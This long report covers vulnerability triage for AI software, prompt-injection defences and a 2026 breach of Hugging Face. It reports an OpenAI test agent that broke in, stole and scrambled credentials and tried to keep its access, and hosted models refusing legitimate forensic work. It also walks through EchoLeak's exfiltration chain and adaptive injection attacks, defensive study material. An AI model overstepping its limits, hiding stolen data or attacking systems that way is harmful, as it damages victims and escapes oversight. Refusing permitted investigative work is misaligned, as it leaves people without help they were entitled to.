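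The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026) lists 54% for the LiteLLM flaw on 8 June. GCVE lists 2.1% for the Starlette flaw on 2 September, the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. That was still higher than the estimate for about 80% of vulnerabilities. EPSS covers attacks anywhere, so it doesn't measure the chance of an attack on a particular company.

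CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. A listing is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it comes late, and the catalogue leaves out attacks that nobody reported. Entries can also be incomplete. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining the two flaws, yet both KEV entries list ransomware use as unknown.

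A decision tree turns such facts into a deadline. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a family of these trees. CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that makes US federal agencies use one. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out its four questions:

1. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
2. Can untrusted people reach the system from a public network?
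3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
4. Does it give them total or only partial control of the software?

The answers determine whether the agency must patch within 3, 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next major upgrade. In the most serious cases, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that only 45.8% of CVEs had SSVC answers from CISA, so agencies have to judge many themselves. The tree also doesn't account for what a system holds, so a gateway with 19 credentials gets the same deadline as an empty test server.

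### How two flaws become one attack

Every web request includes a Host header, which names the site the sender wants. Starlette rebuilt the full address from this header without checking it, but used the original path to choose which function to run. LiteLLM's login check relied on the rebuilt address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), a malformed header could therefore cause the login check to be applied to one address while LiteLLM ran the function at another.

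This alone did not let an attacker run commands, but CVE-2026-42271 did. Exploiting it required a valid key, but any key worked, even one belonging to an ordinary application, because LiteLLM didn't check whether the user was an administrator. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) confirmed that the two flaws together allowed remote code execution without a key.

The security company rated the combination 10.0. Under CVSS 3.1, removing the need for a login raises the exploitability subscore from 2.84 to 3.89 and the overall score from 8.8 to 9.8. If the rater also counts damage beyond the gateway, as GitLab did, the overall score reaches the maximum of 10.0.

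CISA's tree shows the effect on deadlines. CISA answered the tree's questions for each flaw separately, but the last row below treats the two flaws as one that attackers can automate and that gives them total control.

| What the team ranks | Automatable? | Control | Public server, before KEV listing | Private server, after KEV listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM flaw | No | Total | 14 days | 14 days |
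| Starlette flaw | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Both together | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with an investigation |

Each 14-day deadline is reasonable for its own flaw but too long for a gateway with both. Red Hat rated the Starlette flaw moderate because it bypasses no security control "on its own". A scanner that lists one CVE per line will repeat the mistake of judging each flaw in isolation, so Marlpit groups findings by machine and checks whether one flaw gives an attacker what they need to exploit another.

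### How quickly attackers act

The two flaws became public in stages. GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026) is a copy of the LiteLLM maintainers' advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026) is the table's first notice of the Starlette flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | LiteLLM's advisory names version 1.83.7 as the fix |
| 8 May | The CVE record for the LiteLLM flaw appears |
| 22 May | The Python advisory for the Starlette flaw appears |
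| 26 May | The CVE record for the Starlette flaw appears; version 1.0.1 is the fix |
| 1 June | Horizon3.ai confirms that the two flaws work together |
| 8 June | CISA adds the LiteLLM flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 2 September | CISA adds the Starlette flaw and mentions the combination |

Horizon3.ai dates the LiteLLM fix to 8 May, but the advisory had named the fixed version 13 days earlier. None of these notices gives the date of the first attack. Attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw by 8 June, so exploitation began no more than 44 days after the advisory, and possibly much sooner. For the Starlette flaw, the limit is 103 days. These are upper limits for only two flaws, so they can't be used as an average for AI software.

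A company that waited for CVE records would have learned of the LiteLLM flaw 13 days late and the Starlette flaw four days late. Wiz warns that attackers often work from fixes to open-source AI software as soon as they appear in the code, before anyone assigns a CVE. It gives no count of such attacks, but LiteLLM's release process makes them possible. LiteLLM explains that its maintainers fixed CVE-2026-42208, a database flaw that could be exploited without logging in, in a stable release before publishing an advisory. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) dates that advisory to 24 April. Until then, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while users had no notice that the update was urgent.

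The attacker who exploited CVE-2026-59822 on Wiz's decoys a day before its CVE entry appeared may have studied the fix or found the flaw independently. LiteLLM was a target at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four exploit chains against it, so skilled people were already searching its code for flaws.

Marlpit now subscribes to the security advisories of the projects it depends on, so that it can use its exemption from the three-day wait as soon as an advisory names a fix.

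### Four findings at Marlpit

The four findings below are invented, except for the details of the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. In the first, nobody had upgraded Marlpit's standby gateway since April, and it held the same 19 credentials as the main one.

| Finding | CVSS | In KEV? | Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old LiteLLM and Starlette on the standby gateway | 8.7 and 6.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days, with an investigation |
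| PDF library in the program that files customers' emails | 7.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Abandoned image library in the complaint-letter classifier | 5.3 | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Driver for the inference server's GPUs | 8.8 | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |

The driver has the highest CVSS score but comes last, because an attacker could exploit it only if they could already run programs on the inference server. The standby gateway comes before the PDF library because attackers are known to use its flaws and it holds far more credentials.

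Marlpit treats any system that opens outsiders' files as exposed, which is stricter than CISA's definition. This includes the email program and the classifier, since strangers can send files to both. Neither has a public address, so under CISA's definition they would count as unexposed and both flaws would have a 60-day deadline. The other three systems with the PDF library open only Marlpit's own documents, so they keep the 60-day deadline.

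Taking a server off the internet can also extend its patching deadlines. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that doing so can move 76.7% of a system's CVEs to longer deadlines. Tenable sells vulnerability scanners, and the figure measures how much extra time the rules allow, not how many attacks the change prevents.

### Barriers, fixes and tests

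A team can reduce the danger with a temporary barrier while it prepares the upgrade. LiteLLM's advisory suggests blocking the two test functions at the proxy in front of the gateway. Nobody was using Marlpit's standby gateway, so the team cut it off from the network within the hour. The team left the machine running because a shutdown would erase any malware held only in memory. For the PDF flaw, the team sent customers' attachments to the isolated workers that already had the corrected library.

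Version 1.83.7 limits the test functions to administrators, but its login check could still misread a malformed address. OSV rates that problem 9.5 and lists 1.84.0 as the first fixed version, though it notes that most deployments were safe because something in front of LiteLLM checked the header. A team that upgraded to 1.83.7 in April and did nothing further could have remained vulnerable. Marlpit installed the later version that it had already approved for the main gateway.

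A fix can also fail. Voice&Data reports that TrendAI's researchers saw someone bypass the official fix for a critical flaw in a widely used AI gateway. The report names neither the gateway nor the advisory, so customers can't use it to check their own systems. One of the LiteLLM flaws found by Obsidian Security is better documented. It let ordinary users give their own keys access to administrators' functions. According to BestHub's *Low‑Privileged User Can Hijack LiteLLM AI Gateway via a Three‑Step Exploit Chain*, the same mistake appeared in several functions for managing keys, and fixing it took three separate code changes. A company that tested only the first function could have believed the flaw was fixed.

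Marlpit tests the gateway's behaviour as well as its version number. On an isolated copy of the old gateway, an engineer used an ordinary application's key to request a harmless command through a test function, and the gateway ran it. She then sent a request with no key and a malformed Host header, and it passed the login check. This showed that her tests could detect both flaws. Both requests still worked after the upgrade because the new software was on the disk but the old program was still running. After she restarted the gateway, it refused both requests and similar ones to other administrator-only functions.

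### Checking for earlier exploitation

Installing a fix doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it. Horizon3.ai lists signs to look for in old records: requests to the two test functions, unusual Host headers, and unexpected programs started by LiteLLM. The search should cover records going back to when the vulnerable version went into use, because attackers may have known of the flaw before the advisory.

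Marlpit's standby gateway had run the vulnerable version since April. Its request log didn't include Host headers, but it showed three uses of the test functions, all by an engineer setting up a tool. Records of process starts showed nothing unusual, but went back only to July. The team couldn't rule out a break-in before then, so it replaced the provider keys, the master key and the database password. Horizon3.ai recommends changing stored credentials even if a company hasn't patched yet.

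### Why AI software is slow to patch

Many companies receive open-source components inside a supplier's product and have to wait for the supplier to fix them. GCVE lists 16 Red Hat security updates for the Starlette flaw. Red Hat had to rebuild its inference server separately for NVIDIA and AMD chips because each needs different software. The version numbers of the corrected builds appear to be timestamps. If so, both inference server builds were ready about a month after the CVE record, and the last listed product was ready after about three months.

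Accelerator drivers cause a related problem. The driver, the GPU libraries, the machine learning framework and the inference server work together only in certain combinations, so teams often pin all their versions together. When Marlpit tried the corrected driver on a spare machine, the inference server wouldn't start until the team had also upgraded the framework. Because the one-line security fix required new versions of almost all the software beneath the model, the team scheduled it for the next major upgrade, six weeks later. In the meantime, the team checked that only two engineers could start programs on that server.

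An upgrade can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4. But 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. A new framework may add numbers in a different order for speed. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, the small difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

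Marlpit keeps 300 old claims questions with answers approved by handlers. After the trial upgrade, with random sampling switched off, the wording changed in 41 answers and the conclusion changed in two, one of which a handler found was now wrong. Before the trial, the team had agreed to accept up to three wrong conclusions for a security fix, so that an argument over wording could not delay an urgent patch.

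Fixes can also break existing configurations. After LiteLLM's April update, MCP servers that start with a command outside a short approved list no longer run, and ordinary users can't test new servers. A company can add commands to the list, but it has to find out which ones it needs before upgrading. Releases that bundle many changes add to this work. In *May Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer told users that version 1.84.1 contained four weeks of security fixes and advised them to "Upgrade when you can". That advice doesn't help a busy team decide how urgent the upgrade is.

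An abandoned project may never release a fix. The image library in Marlpit's complaint-letter classifier had one author, who hadn't answered a message in 14 months. The team could have fixed the code itself, but would then have had to maintain the library indefinitely. Instead, it met the 14-day deadline by moving the classifier to a worker with no credentials or network connection. It replaced the library a month later, and the classifier's accuracy fell by half a percentage point because the new library resized scanned letters slightly differently.

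## Reducing weaknesses in the model itself

The maintainers of the PDF library fixed its flaw by adding one missing length check. Marlpit's self-hosted model still follows instructions hidden in a repair estimate, and nobody can fix that the same way. The base model's publisher confirmed the problem but couldn't promise a version without it.

### Why a model has no line to correct

A programmer can usually fix a flaw by changing the lines of code that cause it and leaving the rest alone. A model, however, uses the same billions of weights to respond to a hidden instruction and to answer a question about a burst pipe, so training it to resist the instruction also changes weights it uses to answer the question. For example, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents might also overlook a customer's letter asking Marlpit to phone after five o'clock.

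Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Blocking the reported text is quicker but stops very little, because an attacker can reword it. A ten-word sentence with two suitable synonyms for each word can be written in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. The attacker can also change the language, the format or the pretext.

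### What the EchoLeak repair changed

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data by sending an employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other documents and follow the instructions hidden inside. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe four barriers that failed in turn:

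| Barrier | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links from answers | It missed a less common link format |
| The employee would have to click the link | Copilot's answer could include an image, which the employee's software fetched automatically |
| The software loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |

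The image's address contained the stolen data, so fetching the image delivered the data to the attacker.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known exploitation. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

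Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips outside content of embedded images and of links in the missed format. Microsoft's patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These changes limit what reaches the model, but they don't alter its weights or teach it to ignore injected instructions. Microsoft could therefore close this route for every customer at once without solving prompt injection.

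Similar flaws appeared both before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that let a phishing email make the assistant hide inbox data in a link for the user to click. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the provider's servers sent the request that carried the data, so the victim's company might have had no record of it. Researchers reported that flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

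Willison attributes this kind of theft to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these unless a person approves its actions. The security researcher Ariel Fogel, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, considers the rule useful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two of the conditions. At Marlpit, for example, a hidden instruction could make the assistant mislead a handler without sending data anywhere.

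### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence only with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who revised their attempts after each failure. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attack:

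- **Gradient attacks** use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text should help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while a second model scores the results.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers beat every challenge they were given.

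The table shows results for the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks for agents with tools. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last. "Attempts" is the median number before the first success, leaving out cases where the search failed after 800 attempts.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Attempts |
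|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after the document | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Filter: PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Filter: Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Filter: PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Second run with a different request (MELON) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
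| None, but with GPT-5 Mini as the model | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, so a developer who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that they block all attacks. Switching the agent from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini protected it about as well as PIGuard did, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks.

These rates apply to a determined attacker with good information. In the tests of filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely have. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken and did not estimate how often criminals would succeed.

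### Changed instructions and filters

Changing the system prompt is the fastest remedy, because an engineer can do it in minutes. It protects the system only if the model obeys the new instructions instead of the attacker's. In *CapLite* (2026), repeating the user's request still let an average of 13% of attacks succeed across eight small models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that AWS and the training organisation SANS call prompt instructions suggestions and recommend denying actions by default.

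An input filter examines a document before the main model reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that learned only whether each attempt succeeded. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard let through none of the fixed attacks but 28.0% of the adapted ones. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

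Filters did worst when the user relied on a document to specify the action. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole action, and 54.2% when the request was something like "do the tasks on this list". In the second case, an attacker can add a malicious instruction as another item on the list. Marlpit now trains handlers to ask the assistant specific questions instead of telling it to "deal with this letter".

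An output filter checks what the model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. In that test, the attacker tried to extract information by talking to the model directly. A filter does well if it can recognise the information it must block. Copilot's link filter was harder to get right because it had to recognise every form a link could take.

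### Further training and a replaced model

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. One such model, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The trained model completed 73% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the original, so the side effects of training aren't always harmful.

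The newest models resist prompt injection much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested them in November with 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply tries to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. The injected actions were deliberately harmless, because a model may refuse a dangerous action, such as deleting files, yet still follow other instructions planted in a document.

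The attacker consisted of 16 agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
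|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Google DeepMind ran this test on its own models with the defences outside the model switched off, so a finished product might do better. The results show that a company can gain or lose a great deal of protection by changing models, but not how much of Argon's resistance comes from training against injection and how much from its greater general ability.

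For Marlpit, the results for open-weight models are discouraging. The company could replace its self-hosted model with one from a provider, but customers' medical details would then leave its network. Any replacement would also need its own fine-tuning and testing, because it could answer every question differently.

### Separating instructions from data

The remaining remedy accepts that a model may obey injected text and limits what can follow. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. Suppose that a handler asks for a letter telling a customer how much Marlpit will pay for a repair:

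1. The first model sees the handler's request but no documents. It writes a short program that fetches the estimate, extracts the total and drafts a letter to the address in the claim record.
2. The second model reads the estimate and returns the total. It has no tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against the company's policies before every tool call.

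A hidden instruction in the estimate can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read the estimate. It can only change the value the second model returns. The labels are for cases where a changed value would be dangerous. For example, a policy could require that the address on a letter come from the claim record and never from a customer's document.

CaMeL thus guarantees that injected text can't cause an action that the program or the policies rule out. This holds however the attacker words the text, provided the policies are right and the interpreter works as intended. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values are true, so a dishonest repairer could still get a false total into the letter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the interpreter uses a form of Python, which makes it hard to analyse programs in advance or give strong guarantees about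 where information flows.

The design can't easily handle tasks in which a document determines the next step. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attacks would certainly have failed in most cases, but they warned that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The first model also has to write the code that handles a tool's reply before seeing one. Developers must therefore specify the format of every reply in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a modest, one-time job.

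*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Tests in 2026 were less favourable. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used only 40 cases, and the difference between the two defences may be just two successful attacks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

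Less strict designs let the agent complete more tasks. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, and their attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Progent's developers had reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks.

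Few companies can simply install CaMeL. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, says no mainstream software for running agents has adopted it.

The next table compares the remedies. The times are Marlpit's invented estimates. The measurements come from different tests, so they show the size of each effect more reliably than the exact ranking of the remedies.

| Remedy | Time at Marlpit | Main side effect | Recent measurement |
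|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | An afternoon | Few lost tasks | 95% to 99% of search attacks succeeded (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Input filter | One week, plus a delay on each request | Removes harmless text | 28.0% of adapted attacks passed PIGuard (Ma and colleagues) |
| Output filter | One week | May block harmless answers | No leaks in 15,000 attacks (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*) |
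| Further training | Six weeks and rented GPUs | Changes unrelated answers | 96% of search attacks succeeded (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Replaced model | Two months | May change any answer | Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios (Kurakin and colleagues) |
| Separated instructions and data | Three months for the whole assistant | Fewer tasks completed | 2.5% of attacks succeeded, with 27.5% of tasks completed (*The Devil is in the Context*) |

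### Do partial defences raise an attacker's cost?

Developers reply to results like these that no single defence has to be perfect, because an attack takes more effort with each one added. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence, but their reason is that stronger models can write more complex injections. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

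The measurements offer little support for this argument for instructions and filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. If an attempt costs 10 cents, an attacker would pay $4.60 instead of $1.30. The median excludes the 29% of cases in which the search failed, so it understates the protection, but even all 800 attempts would cost only $80. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, and in the EchoLeak case, one email got past four barriers in a real product.

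The argument is much stronger for the best-trained models. Within 150 attempts, no attacking model weaker than Gemini 4 Argon beat Argon in more than about 3% of scenarios. These weaker attackers included three open-weight models, which a criminal could run without a provider noticing. But when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320, so this protection will shrink as attackers get access to better models.

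Forcing an attacker to make extra attempts also helps more if someone can see them. An attacker who experiments on Marlpit's assistant has to send in a new document each time, and three refused lookups in one conversation raise an alarm. However, Marlpit's base model is public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and send Marlpit only the version that worked. Marlpit's fine-tuning might stop the attack from working, but Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks developed by trained attacking models carry over to other models reasonably well.

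Marlpit therefore uses filters to reduce the number of attacks and relies on limits outside the model to keep a successful one from doing much harm.

### How Marlpit repaired its assistant

On the day of the finding, the team contained the flaw by stopping the assistant from reading new repair estimates. Handlers opened them by hand instead, which took about four minutes each. The lookup tool already blocked unapproved requests for other customers' claims, so the team did not have to rush the fix.

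The team had already changed the standing instructions, but a tester had got past them on her 47th attempt. It then compared two other remedies. The first was a new release of the base model, which the publisher had trained to resist injection. The second used CaMeL's separation, but only for estimates. A copy of the model without tools reads each estimate and fills in a form with the date, the repairer's registration number, the total and one of 12 causes of damage. The assistant sees only the form, which has no field for free text.

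To test the repair, the team reran the worst of the original estimates and the tester's successful one 200 times each. An automated attacker then wrote 300 variations, a third of them with harmless goals, as in the test by Kurakin and colleagues. The engineers who built the repair didn't see these variations beforehand, so they couldn't tune it to pass. The team also ran every attack on the existing assistant, because an attack that no longer works there can't show that the repair helped.

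To check ordinary performance, the team tested the repaired assistant on its 300 approved claims questions and allowed at most three wrong conclusions, the same limit as for a security patch. It added 50 genuine letters containing customer requests to see whether the assistant ignored reasonable ones.

| Test | Changed instructions only | New base model | Existing model with the form |
|---|---|---|---|
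| Worst original estimate, 200 runs | 0 failures | 0 failures | 0 failures |
| Tester's estimate, 200 runs | 38 failures | 3 failures | 0 failures |
| 300 new variations, one run each | 21 failures | 8 failures | 2 failures |
| Claims questions with a wrong conclusion | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Genuine requests missed in 50 letters | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Changing the instructions alone blocked the worst original estimate, so it couldn't be used to compare the remedies. The new base model resisted most of the other attacks but missed seven genuine requests, including one from a customer who wanted letters in large print. The team rejected the model and sent the publisher the examples.

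The form's two failures came from ordinary code, which passed the full text of the estimate to the assistant when the reading model couldn't fill in a field. An engineer removed that fallback, so a handler now completes any missing field, and the team repeated all the tests without a failure. This result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The design itself is a better reason for confidence, because an estimate's text no longer reaches a model with tools. A hidden instruction can still falsify the total, so handlers see the original estimate beside the form.

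Customers' letters can't be reduced to the fixed fields of a form, so once the assistant has read one, the program removes its ability to request any other claim for the rest of that conversation. Handlers who need to check for duplicates start a new conversation.

The team released the repaired assistant gradually, first to ten handlers for three days, then to a quarter of the claims staff for a week, and then to everyone. They decided in advance to stop if handlers had to correct more than 5% of the forms.

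The team kept the previous signed model, instructions and settings together for rollback, since restoring only one of them could create an untested combination. Going back to the old assistant would also bring back the flaw, so the team would roll back to the contained version, in which handlers open estimates by hand.

The team had to switch to the contained version on the second day of the wider release. A large repair firm had changed the layout of its estimates, and the form began to show the tax as the total. Corrections reached 9% by noon, and an engineer made the switch in four minutes. She added the new layout to the tests, corrected the form's instructions and restarted the release with the first ten handlers.

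## Responding to a breach

When the repaired assistant began to misread estimates, an engineer fixed this by switching to the contained version. A company can't undo a break-in that way, because the intruder may still have copies of credentials, hidden programs or access to a second machine. Marlpit therefore wrote a response plan in advance, drawing mainly on the unusually well-documented intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

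### How the intrusion unfolded

An AI agent running on OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking ability. It got in through the workers that process datasets uploaded by the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a malicious dataset made one of these workers run the attacker's code.

The company's technical timeline of 27 July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an earlier step in which a dataset's settings made the loading program read files on the worker itself, including its passwords and source code. A second flaw in the same program then let the attacker run code. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had restricted which web addresses a dataset could load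 from. The restriction didn't cover files already on the worker.

The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | The agent set up a base on an outside machine |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | It looked for ways in |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | It entered Hugging Face's production systems and took control of several clusters |
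| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | It used stolen credentials on the internal network and reached source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | It copied data out and tried to keep its access until Hugging Face cut it off |

Hugging Face sorted these roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Most of the actions failed. Only 56 actions, about 0.3%, sent data out, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*.

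The agent took about 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to controlling several clusters of machines. The decisive credential was in a stored object that held 136 keys. The credential belonged to an internal connection service, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given it full administrator rights on more than one cluster. noze dates the credential's use to 22:43 UTC on Saturday. The agent's last recorded action came 39 and a half hours later.

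### Why the response started late

Several monitoring systems produced warnings, and a language model connected them into one finding. But according to ZenML and Hatagale, the system rated the finding too low to alert the staff on call. noze says instead that nothing connected the warnings during the attack. The first account is more likely, because Hugging Face's own disclosure says the connected warnings revealed the intrusion.

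None of these accounts gives the time of the first warning or when a person saw it. The delay must have been shorter than the two and a half days the agent spent inside. If somebody had cut off the worker within 13 hours of the first code running there, the agent would not yet have controlled several clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests weekend cover was part of the problem, as it was in Marlpit's Sunday test.

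### What Hugging Face repaired and what it found

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the loading program and at first rebuilt only the compromised machines. It later rebuilt whole clusters from scratch. Repairing them piece by piece would have been risky, because the agent had left 11 machines with programs that could start again after someone deleted them.

Hugging Face also replaced credentials for clusters the agent had not entered. One stolen key was for signing login tokens, so the agent could make valid tokens. Cancelling existing tokens would have achieved little until the company replaced that key. According to Forkast, each cluster now has separate credentials for the connection service, and containers can no longer reach the metadata service that gives out cloud credentials.

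Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading the company's findings as broader than they are.

| Finding | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened five customer datasets | Their names and files suggest a link to the test's exercises | Whether every file contained a solution |
| It read an internal database but made no changes and took no bulk copy | Network records and the machines that Hugging Face examined | Whether smaller amounts of data left |
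| It could change source code, but no unauthorised change reached users | A review of code changes; published packages and container images matched their expected hashes | What it learned from the code it could read |

The agent also read records of searches on the dataset server. The total of 17,600 actions includes only those that Hugging Face could recover, partly from logs on the outside machine that the agent used as its base. Few victims will be able to get an attacker's own logs. According to Breached.company, the findings of OpenAI's report and of an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research match Hugging Face's forensic findings.

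### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face used language models to review 17,600 actions in hours. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work.

The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious programs. A provider's safeguards classify a request mainly by its text, which can be the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. For example, asking a model to explain how a malicious program steals passwords looks much like asking it to help write one.

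Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the model's size as about 753 billion weights. Hugging Face used a quantised version that NVIDIA (2026) had released on 25 June, two weeks before the attack began, under a licence that allows commercial use. It ran the model on its own machines, so the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, never left its systems.

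The agent had split, scrambled and compressed the secrets it stole, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of them. GLM-5.2 worked out the method and found the key, which the agent had left in its own logs. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found in the first search, most of the stolen ones would have kept working.

### Should providers make exceptions for investigators?

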